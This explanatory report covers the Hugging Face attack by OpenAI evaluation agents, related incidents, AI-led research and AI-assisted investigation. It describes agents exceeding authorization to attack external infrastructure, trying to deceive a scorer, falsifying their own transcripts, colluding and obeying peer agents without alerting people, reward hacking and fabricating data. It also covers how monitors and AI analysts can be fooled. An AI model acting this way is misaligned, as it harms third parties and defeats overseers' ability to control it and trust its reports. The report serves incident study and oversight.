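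OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks. Roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board between July 8 and July 13 and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that customers use, but with reduced safeguards.

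The board began when one agent asked for help on a task it could not solve. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. They divided up the work, and one agent issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. When the attack on Hugging Face started, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined in.

The agents attacked Hugging Face largely because they were mistaken about how they would be scored. An ExploitGym task asks an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of secret text. The agents soon found a way to work out the text without exploiting the flaw. But they had read the published paper about the test, and they concluded that an automated scorer would also check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the text. They spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked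 and how to deceive it, and they attacked Hugging Face to look for clues. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the text it already had.

### How the explanation changed

In its first public account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had broken into Hugging Face to get test solutions. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail, including how the agents had rationalized their behavior. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that the company was still investigating.

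METR later concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to understand the scorer. An analysis of transcripts from 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or records of earlier attempts. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or earlier records for about 30%. AI agents did this classification, and METR did not have time to check it closely. The two motives overlap, because a record of an earlier attempt might reveal both a solution and how the scorer had judged it. OpenAI's July account was more incomplete than wrong, but the difference matters for preventing a repeat, because keeping test solutions off the internet would not have stopped an agent that already had the secret text and wanted to fool a scorer.

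METR's understanding changed as OpenAI supplied more data. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285. OpenAI later calculated that those 285 covered only around 30% of the relevant agent activity. On their third visit, in mid-August, the investigators received nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. They learned only then that some agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts.

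### What OpenAI can explain

OpenAI's account is strongest on the sequence of events, and the technical report gives the main steps to the minute. METR tested how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 messages at random from the board and searching for the agents that had sent them. It found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for six more. The investigators estimated that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Much of the rest was missing because transcripts ended early or an agent's virtual machine had reset and lost its recent history.

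The agents had also tampered with the evidence. They expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so they developed ways to make a transcript show a different action or result from the real one. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small, obvious tests of the technique, but METR could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI's report says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different attempts or different logs. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own, and neither report resolves the discrepancy.

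The evidence about what triggered the behavior is also good. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to find and use the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

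These two conditions are hard to separate, because an agent with an impossible task will keep working for longer. Investigators could separate them by giving agents solvable and unsolvable tasks with the same limit on reasoning, but OpenAI did not report such an experiment. In preliminary tests of safeguards, OpenAI gave a model the system prompt and scaffolding from its commercial products, and the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. These tests don't show which part of the setup mattered most.

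ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks, about 270 to 360, are impossible to solve in the intended way. If that estimate is right, models had already produced correct answers to at least 70 of them some other way. When a test has broken tasks, a surprisingly high score is a sign of cheating that a developer can look for without reading any transcripts.

### What OpenAI can only suggest

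OpenAI is more cautious about where in training these tendencies came from. It used monitors to search the chains of thought, actions and answers from millions of past training and test runs. One pattern it found was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developer did not intend. One agent in training had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke through to where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score, and reinforcement learning then strengthened that behavior. Another agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the site had no control for that. The agent took over the machine it was running on, changed the time from there and also earned a reward.

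In one training run that contributed to the main model, agents became more likely to probe systems outside their task as the run went on. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this communication arose from training in which agents had an official tool for working together. The agents learned that cooperation helped, and in rare cases they found ways to cooperate without the tool.

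These explanations are plausible, and OpenAI words them carefully. OpenAI says the rewards for probing "may have contributed" to what the model did in July, and the rewards for improvised communication "likely" made a message board a more obvious idea. The caution is justified because many things change during a training run, and a monitor that reads chains of thought may detect more misbehavior simply because models have begun to write about it more openly. Retraining a copy of the model without the broken tasks or the collaboration tool would be a stronger test, but OpenAI has not reported doing this.

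The outside investigators could not determine how the behavior arose in training because that question fell outside the terms they had agreed with OpenAI. One researcher told them that training in collaboration might explain why agents took orders from each other, but they did not investigate this.

According to OpenAI's account, the main model was in training while the first message board and the unintended internet access were available. If using them helped agents score well, training would have strengthened the habit of looking for them. In that case, whoever saw the board in late May saw one of the causes of the July attack while there was still time to remove it.

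### What remains unexplained

Neither OpenAI nor METR reported any interpretability work on the incident, so the mechanism is unknown. They do have the agents' chain of thought, which is unusually frank. One agent wrote that the user had authorized only the target server and not Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already doing it. METR checked between 10 and 30 transcripts and found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its assignment.

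Anthropic's investigation of Claude Mythos 5 showed that a model's written reasoning can mislead, so the written reasoning of OpenAI's agents is not enough to conclude that they knew they were doing wrong and did it anyway. Investigators could learn more from replays, for example by removing the other agents' messages just before an agent joined the attack and seeing whether it still joined. But METR had no access to the main model, and OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers had none either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

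Replays might also show why copies of the same model behaved differently. A few agents read the board, called the attack unethical and left. Another hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, calling the message authorization. OpenAI concludes that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. That conclusion describes the failure well but doesn't explain why some agents resisted.

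The agents' loyalty to each other is also puzzling. Several ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. Yet METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered telling a person what was going on, and none of those agents did.

Nobody has established why the attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, and by early that day all eleven agents that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators were gone. METR suspects that some outside process killed them, but it doesn't know which.

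### Was it a one-off?

Some people at OpenAI believe the attack was a one-off with simple fixes. The technical report is more guarded but tends toward the same view, calling the incident "an outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and a stream of messages from other agents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts argue basic security controls could have prevented many of these incidents. The large effect of ordinary product safeguards supports this view. On July 28, OpenAI stated that it had so far found nothing else of comparable severity or scale.

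Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* says that a well-known OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon seemed spooked.

The strongest reason for doubt is that a simple fix failed. OpenAI closed the known flaw and rebuilt the package store on July 6, but the agents found another way out within two days. On July 19, agents based on a different internal model came across material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. METR adds that similar boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents.

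On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They had found roughly 17,000 posts there from OpenAI's agents. Someone had since deleted the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*, the company said it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents.

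The public learned about the wiki only because the agents had used a website that keeps its history. Outsiders could use that history to reconstruct what the agents wrote. They could not see the agents' instructions, rewards or reasoning, so only OpenAI could investigate why the agents had done this.

On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more cases, the earliest from October 2025. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) describes them as models hiding mistakes and making up data, which fits about half of them. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, models tried to conceal errors and invented missing historical figures. Another model looked for other people's exposed login keys and made up the company earnings it needed when it still could not get them. An unreleased model from the Astra family wrote summaries for its own later use, and OpenAI found 27 that included instructions to ignore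 its developer's messages.

The other cases are more like the events that led up to the Hugging Face attack. On two occasions, models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public sites even though their instructions limited them to local files. Agents in separate training tasks used the package store to trade requests and answers.

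*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that after OpenAI gave some staff access to a model built for long tasks, the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited use. It published this account on July 20, the day it connected its agents to Hugging Face.

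Axios also reported in September that tens of thousands of episodes were still under review. These were not confirmed incidents.

Anthropic had similar problems. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which the company published on October 9, describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

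In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it apparently did little harm. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in October. The company did not discover the intrusion of January 2026 until August, an even longer delay.

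These cases are good evidence that the Hugging Face attack was not a one-off. In many of them, an agent lacked a file, a tool or permission, and it looked for a way around the obstacle instead of stopping to ask. Fried and Sabin reach a similar conclusion. The cases don't show how common the behavior is, because developers went looking for it after July and have not published the number of runs they searched. Neither company has disclosed another incident as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. Its severity may well have depended on a rare combination of circumstances, even if the tendency behind it is common.

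The security experts are probably right that a properly isolated network could have contained the agents, but isolation would not have changed how the models respond to an impossible task. OpenAI appears to accept both points. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the incidents resulted from both inadequate internal controls and capabilities that grew faster than the company expected.

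OpenAI's new disclosure procedure does not require it to explain an incident before reporting it. Any employee can flag a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, especially those affecting other organizations, will take longer, though OpenAI may issue an initial notice while still investigating. An employee who thinks the company should disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders if others disagree. The procedure is voluntary, and legal or security obligations can delay the publication of details. It also starts only when somebody notices a problem, so it would not have shortened the two months Anthropic took in the police tip case, or helped OpenAI link its agents to the events at Hugging Face sooner.

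### Did AI-led research cause these incidents?

None of the published accounts attributes the incidents to AI having done the research. OpenAI cites four patterns in its models' behavior: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It also cites missing safeguards and its own failure to escalate warnings. Humans made several of the critical decisions. OpenAI's researchers launched the ExploitGym runs, and on June 27 its on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

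OpenAI comes closest to such an explanation when it remarks on scale. It says it tries to repair faulty training tasks, but the number of tasks, unstable infrastructure and subtle configuration errors make it hard to ensure that every problem has a legitimate solution. A company could have this difficulty whether people or models wrote the tasks.

AI-led research could therefore have contributed without appearing in any of these accounts. To find out, an investigator would need to know who or what wrote the broken tasks and whether a person checked them, and OpenAI has not published that information.

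## How much of AI development is done by AI, and do staff still understand the result?

### What AI does at the developers

Developers generally disclose little about how much of their work AI does. Anthropic discloses the most. In an October 2026 securities filing, it reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company had said only that the share was a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, the shared code that runs its products and research.

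A person can decide what a program should do and leave all of the typing to Claude, so Claude's share of the code overstates its share of development. Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate, so the company relies on Claude for the measurement too.

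Some of the remaining decisions may also be moving to AI. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude did so 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These figures don't cover the ordinary decisions that fill most of a working day.

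### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, which had also investigated the Hugging Face attack. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's review of internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, along with about fifteen interviews. METR did not try out the unreleased models itself. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although they give it access and free use of their models.

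Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The published part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

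That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The estimate also drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

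METR attributes most of the current speed-up to AI, perhaps 80%, but is substantially uncertain about this. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

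Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and list what it could not discuss, including measures of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment of data that Anthropic supplied.

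Anthropic itself was unsure how much AI was speeding up its development work. The public version of its August risk report put the speed-up below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. "Roughly two" would have been a fairer public description than "less than two".

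A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

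Many outside experts had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The acceleration is also harder to see from outside because some of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic uses internally and has not released.

### How understanding could fall behind

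None of these figures measures how well staff understand the result. A company could hand over all of its coding to AI and still know its systems well if people read and discussed everything the AI wrote. That could fail to happen in several ways, which affect different parts of the work.

Bugs in training code are especially easy to miss. A bug in a booking website is usually obvious because a page fails to load, but a training run with a bug may finish normally and produce a working model whose behavior is slightly different. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning was an error of this kind, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Suppose an agent rewrites the script that passes a model's answers to the grader, and the new version drops everything after the first 4,000 words. Reinforcement learning would no longer reward the model for getting the end of a long answer right. An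 employee who skims 600 changed lines that are tidy and pass their tests could easily approve the change. Investigators would then have to work out, months later, why the model's long reports end in invented figures.

AI-made training data and graders cause a different problem. Staff can read a scoring rule that a colleague wrote as ordinary code, but when a model scores answers from a page of instructions, they can read the instructions and not how the model applies them. To explain why one answer received a 7 and another a 4, they then have to explain the behavior of an opaque model.

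When AI makes experiments quick to run, developers can also end up adopting changes without knowing why they seem to work. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. A researcher needs some reason to expect an idea to work before spending two days on it, but if an agent can test it in a few minutes, a team can try 100 changes and keep whichever ones raise the score. Even if none of the 100 had any real effect, about five would pass a test with a 5% false positive rate. The team would then have added five changes to its training method that nobody could explain.

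New models may also arrive before staff finish studying the old ones, as happened with GPT-5.5 and the goblin habit. If the time between models halves and investigations take as long as before, twice as many models will inherit a fault before anyone finds it.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers must be working to double the pace of progress. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If each factor used to supply half of the growth, and total growth doubles while compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

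Better algorithms require both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labor, so making progress two to three times faster takes about four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times because ideas become harder to find as a field advances. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times on average. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence because people had voted with emoji.

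Cotra compares this to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. The comparison fits researchers' output better than their understanding. Someone who lived through those ten days would read, make mistakes and remember what went wrong, while a researcher who gets ten days' results because agents did most of the work may remember only what was in the agents' summaries.

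The Decoder quotes Anthropic's warning that if AI eventually develops its own successors without people, rare cases of misalignment (a model pursuing something its developer did not intend) could become "more frequent but less understood". Anthropic presents this as one possible future, and METR's findings suggest that this had not happened by October 2026.

### Attention per line

Anthropic also reported in its filing that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose an engineer used to contribute 100 lines a day and a colleague spent an hour reviewing them, or 36 seconds per line. If the engineer now contributes 4,500 lines and the colleague still spends an hour, each line gets 0.8 seconds.

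However, review time has probably increased, because engineers who write less code have more time to read it. If an engineer used to write code for four hours a day and now spends those hours on review as well, they have five hours to review 4,500 lines. Review time per line then falls to about 11% of its earlier level.

Reviewers can also concentrate on the code that matters most. If 5% of the new lines affect how models are trained and reviewers spend half of the original hour on them, each of those lines gets eight seconds, or 22% of the earlier attention, while the other lines get about 1%. But this helps only if reviewers can tell in advance which lines matter, and few people would have picked out the reward for a little-used personality as important.

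Counting lines exaggerates the problem in one way, because much of the new code may be tests and throwaway scripts that nobody needs to remember. But it also understates the problem. In 2024 each line had a human author who had usually thought about it for longer than any reviewer would. Most lines no longer have one, and a calculation about review time doesn't count that loss.

Another argument about the 45-fold rise comes from the discussion of an essay by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as design, and every piece of software needed both in fixed proportion. Even if coding became instant, engineers could do at most twice as much of the other work, so they would produce at most twice as much code. A 45-fold rise therefore means either that AI has taken over much of the other work too, or that each hour of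 human thought now goes with more than 20 times as much code. In both cases, staff would know less about any particular piece of code.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on its progress toward automating AI research, says that human code review has become a bottleneck. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, which METR reviewed, lists code review among the measures that can block harmful actions by its models. The pressure on reviewers therefore affects safety as well as staff's knowledge of the code.

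### Skills that fade

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person in charge of the cases the machine can't handle. These tend to be the hardest cases, and the person now has less practice than before.

Bainbridge argued that practice matters because manual skills deteriorate without use and people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. They also develop a good sense of how a process behaves only by controlling it and seeing the results. Monitoring is a poor substitute, since even a motivated person can't stay attentive for much more than half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens.

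Early automated plants worked well partly because former manual operators supervised them. Bainbridge warned that those plants relied on skills the next generation of operators would not have. AI developers may now be in the same position. An engineer who wrote training code by hand in 2022 may notice that an agent's version handles long answers strangely. Someone hired in 2026 who has only directed agents has had fewer chances to learn how training code normally behaves.

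The paper's last irony is that the more rarely an automated system needs human intervention, the more its owner has to spend on training people to intervene. A developer whose agents almost never fail therefore needs to work hardest to keep its staff able to investigate a failure, even though that work seems least necessary then.

The comparison with plant operators isn't exact. An operator may have only seconds to take over, while an incident investigator usually has days. Engineers who direct agents are also busy all day, and even if they no longer code, they are probably getting better at specifying tasks and spotting implausible results, both of which an investigator needs to do.

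A study of colonoscopies provides some evidence that AI can have the effect Bainbridge described. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In examinations without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may have caused the drop. It also concerns a visual skill, which may fade differently from the ability to reason about code.

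### What researchers have measured among programmers

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on comprehension. In it, 52 mostly junior software engineers completed short tasks with a Python library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the code. Everyone then took a quiz on the ideas they had just used. Engineers without AI averaged 67%, and those with it averaged 50%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill closest to incident investigation. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance.

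Participants who asked the assistant to explain ideas did much better on the quiz than those who only had it write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious engineers who would have scored well anyway.

This is good evidence that handing a task to AI can reduce what a person learns from it. It doesn't show how much an experienced researcher at Anthropic forgets after a year of directing agents, because the participants were new to the library, the tasks were short, and the quiz came immediately afterward. Such trials are becoming harder to run because many programmers no longer want to do some of their work without AI.

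The main evidence about developers' own staff is an August 2025 survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, reported with 53 in-depth interviews in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). More than half of the respondents thought they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work. Some worried about losing technical depth. The company described a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by relying on it. Bainbridge made nearly the same argument in 1983.

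Those answers record what people feared, since nobody tested their skills. They also came before Claude went from leading almost none of the company's research to leading a quarter of it.

Such answers need to be read cautiously. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to support its argument that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research, but METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to questions like these are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed with the company's conclusion, but only because of other evidence. If staff can't reliably judge how much AI helps them, a survey of how well they understand AI-written code would probably be no more accurate.

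Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines behavior instead of opinions, using about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. People with more expertise in the subject got more work out of Claude per instruction.

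Anthropic found that people in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks. If people with no programming training can get working software, then the fact that software works doesn't show that the person who requested it understands it.

No published study has tested whether staff at AI developers understand less than they did two years ago. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report AI's share of research, how well they oversee agents' actions, and how they allocate computing power. A company could do well on all three while its employees understood very little of what the agents had built. The claim that understanding is declining at AI developers is therefore a reasonable inference from the volume of work, the trial with junior engineers and research in other professions. Nobody knows how large the effect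 is.

### The dispute over Amazon's outages

In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had several serious outages within a week. The worst lasted six hours and kept millions of customers from checking out, opening their accounts or seeing prices. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that internal documents referred to a "trend of incidents" connected with "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon disputed this, saying that only one incident involved AI tools directly and that AI-written code had not caused it. It said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

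Such a trend proves little unless we know how common AI-assisted changes are. If engineers use AI for 80% of all changes, then about 80% of outages should follow an AI-assisted change even if AI has no effect on the risk of an outage. The documents would be strong evidence only if AI-assisted changes caused outages more often than other changes of similar size and difficulty, and neither side has published that comparison.

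Amazon's own version is in some ways more relevant to staff understanding than the version it rejected. An engineer who acts on bad advice about a system either doesn't know the advice is wrong or doesn't check it, whereas bad code can get past even an engineer who understands the system well. People followed outdated wikis long before AI, but they could see how old the page was, which an agent's confidently worded summary may not show.

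Amazon responded by requiring senior engineers to do additional reviews of AI-assisted changes. This suggests the company saw a problem with oversight, whether or not it blamed the code. The reviews rely on people who learned the systems before AI did most of the work, and Bainbridge expected that kind of skill to run out.

### Reasons to think that little is lost

AI also produces more explanation than human programmers usually do. Engineers often leave code undocumented, and when one resigns, the reasons for many decisions are lost. An agent can document every function, write tests for it and answer questions about it, and its transcript records every command it ran. In the dental clinic example, where agents wrote, scored and reviewed the training tasks, an investigator might find a far more complete record than a human team would have left.

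Nobody could read the reasons for a model's behavior from its weights in 2022 either, so developers had no such understanding to lose. When the goblin habit surprised OpenAI's staff, an AI agent, Codex, helped them find the cause. AI that summarized alerts for every team might also have helped before the Hugging Face attack, when warnings failed to reach the right people.

Programmers have stopped understanding part of how their software works before, without much harm. Compilers translate their code into processor instructions that hardly anyone reads. Most of the people who wrote such instructions by hand have retired, and software can still be repaired.

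People also still make the most important choices. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led only 26% of the company's research and development in August. METR concluded that AI could not yet contribute highly significant work to the core of training on its own. This is perhaps the best evidence that staff still understand that core, since they could hardly do the decisive work there without knowing how it fits together.

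These arguments are strong against the claim that developers no longer understand how they build models, but weaker on whether staff could explain a particular incident. A compiler follows a precise specification, so a programmer can predict what it will do without reading its output, but an agent fills in whatever its instructions leave open, and an investigator would need to know about those choices. Tests are useful, but a model that writes both the code and the tests can build the same misunderstanding into both. Documentation written by a model, like the PocketOS agent's confession, may be plausible without giving the real reasons. The full transcript of a month's work by thousands of agents is too long for any person to read, so staff would have to use another model to find out what it contains.

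Being in charge of the research direction doesn't ensure that staff can explain incidents, because incidents often start in details that leaders would never look at, such as the reward for one ChatGPT personality or the setup of a package store. Writing tasks, maintaining graders and configuring test environments are natural to delegate to AI first, since they are tedious and easy to specify. Staff may therefore still understand how their models are designed but lose track of the kinds of details where OpenAI found the causes of its incidents.

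## Can AI systems be relied on to investigate other AI systems?

### Sixty-five years of reading

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts, which METR reports often ran to many millions of tokens. If they averaged two million, the total would be 2.6 billion. A person reading 250 words a minute, or about 20,000 tokens an hour, would need 130,000 hours, or 65 working years, to read everything once. It would probably take longer, because commands, code and the agents' clipped notes to each other are slower to read than ordinary English.

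By their third visit, the investigators could process 400 million tokens a minute with OpenAI's models, enough to read the 2.6 billion tokens of transcripts in six and a half minutes. Over six days they used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Paying people $50 an hour to read the transcripts once would cost $6.5 million.

Simple text searches help with part of the work. OpenAI found most of the relevant transcripts by searching for the address of the agents' message board. But an investigator can't learn from a search for "Hugging Face" whether an agent thought it had permission to attack the company. METR concluded that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time available, so investigators of an incident this size have to use AI or leave most of the evidence unread.

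### How the investigators used AI

The three investigators gave questions to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often split the work among subagents, which could split it further, so a single question might involve a large tree of agents.

The most systematic part was twelve sweeps through all the transcripts, each looking for one kind of behavior, such as attempts to deceive people. Sol read every transcript in sections, listed the entries that seemed relevant, explained each one, and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the others, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions with examples. The investigators read these write-ups and looked at selected passages themselves.

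The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. At 500 words a page, a person could read a thousand pages in about 33 hours, but checking them against the transcripts would take far longer. The investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of the twelve sweeps.

METR describes three main limits of this method. The first is that the agents made mistakes, some of which nobody caught for a while. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol searched for agents that had considered alerting a person and returned ten cases, of which the investigators accepted between three and six. They could check ten cases by hand, but not the roughly 700 agents that Sol classified as having joined the attack.

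Searches also missed evidence that was in the transcripts. On the second visit, an agent searched the roughly 285 transcripts then available for the writers of 15 messages about the attack and found three. OpenAI's more detailed search of the same transcripts found six. Either result was enough to show that most of the relevant activity was missing from the set, so OpenAI later supplied a fuller one. Missing this much evidence matters much more when investigators are trying to establish whether something happened at all.

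The second limit is that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. One of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a description that made it look harmless. Sol's summary did not clearly say that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second Sol agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first agent may have made the behavior sound too concerning, since other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR saw no outright lie in either account, but anyone trying to establish whether the attacking agents knew they were doing wrong would be relying on summaries like these.

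Third, the method offered no protection against an analyst that tried to mislead the investigators. They did not notice Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They also worried that reading thousands of messages in which agents recruited each other might make an analyst more likely to collude with those agents.

METR also found that some agents had altered entries in their own transcripts, so even a perfect reader could have drawn false conclusions.

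### Sol as analyst and suspect

About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of Sol, and their transcripts were among those that Sol analyzed. This conflict of interest undermines Sol's findings, as it would those of an employee asked to investigate a break-in that they had joined.

The comparison with a person is imperfect, because an employee has a job and a reputation to protect, while a copy of Sol might have no stake in what happens to other copies. It could still be a poor choice of analyst. If training made Sol inclined to treat approval from other agents as permission, Sol could join an attack that its peers had approved and later, as an analyst, say that the approval excused the attack. The second reviewer's comment on the malicious change fits this explanation, although one example can't establish it.

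Sol's record was another reason for caution. In a June evaluation on software tasks, METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. Cheating on a software task is different from misreporting what another agent did, but an analyst can also take a shortcut by writing a convincing report without reading everything.

The investigators could not question the main model in the attack, because OpenAI had encrypted it and blocked access even for its own researchers. This is sensible containment, since the model can't attack anyone while nobody can run it, but it also rules out replays, follow-up questions and any examination of the model's internal activity. Anthropic used these methods to revise its first explanation of the Mythos 5 incident.

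Investigators could count how many agents had written about the ExploitGym scorer, but they could not test whether an agent would still have attacked if it had known that nobody would check its transcript. Sol was still available, so they could have replayed the decisions of its copies, but they would then have had to assume that the main model would respond the same way.

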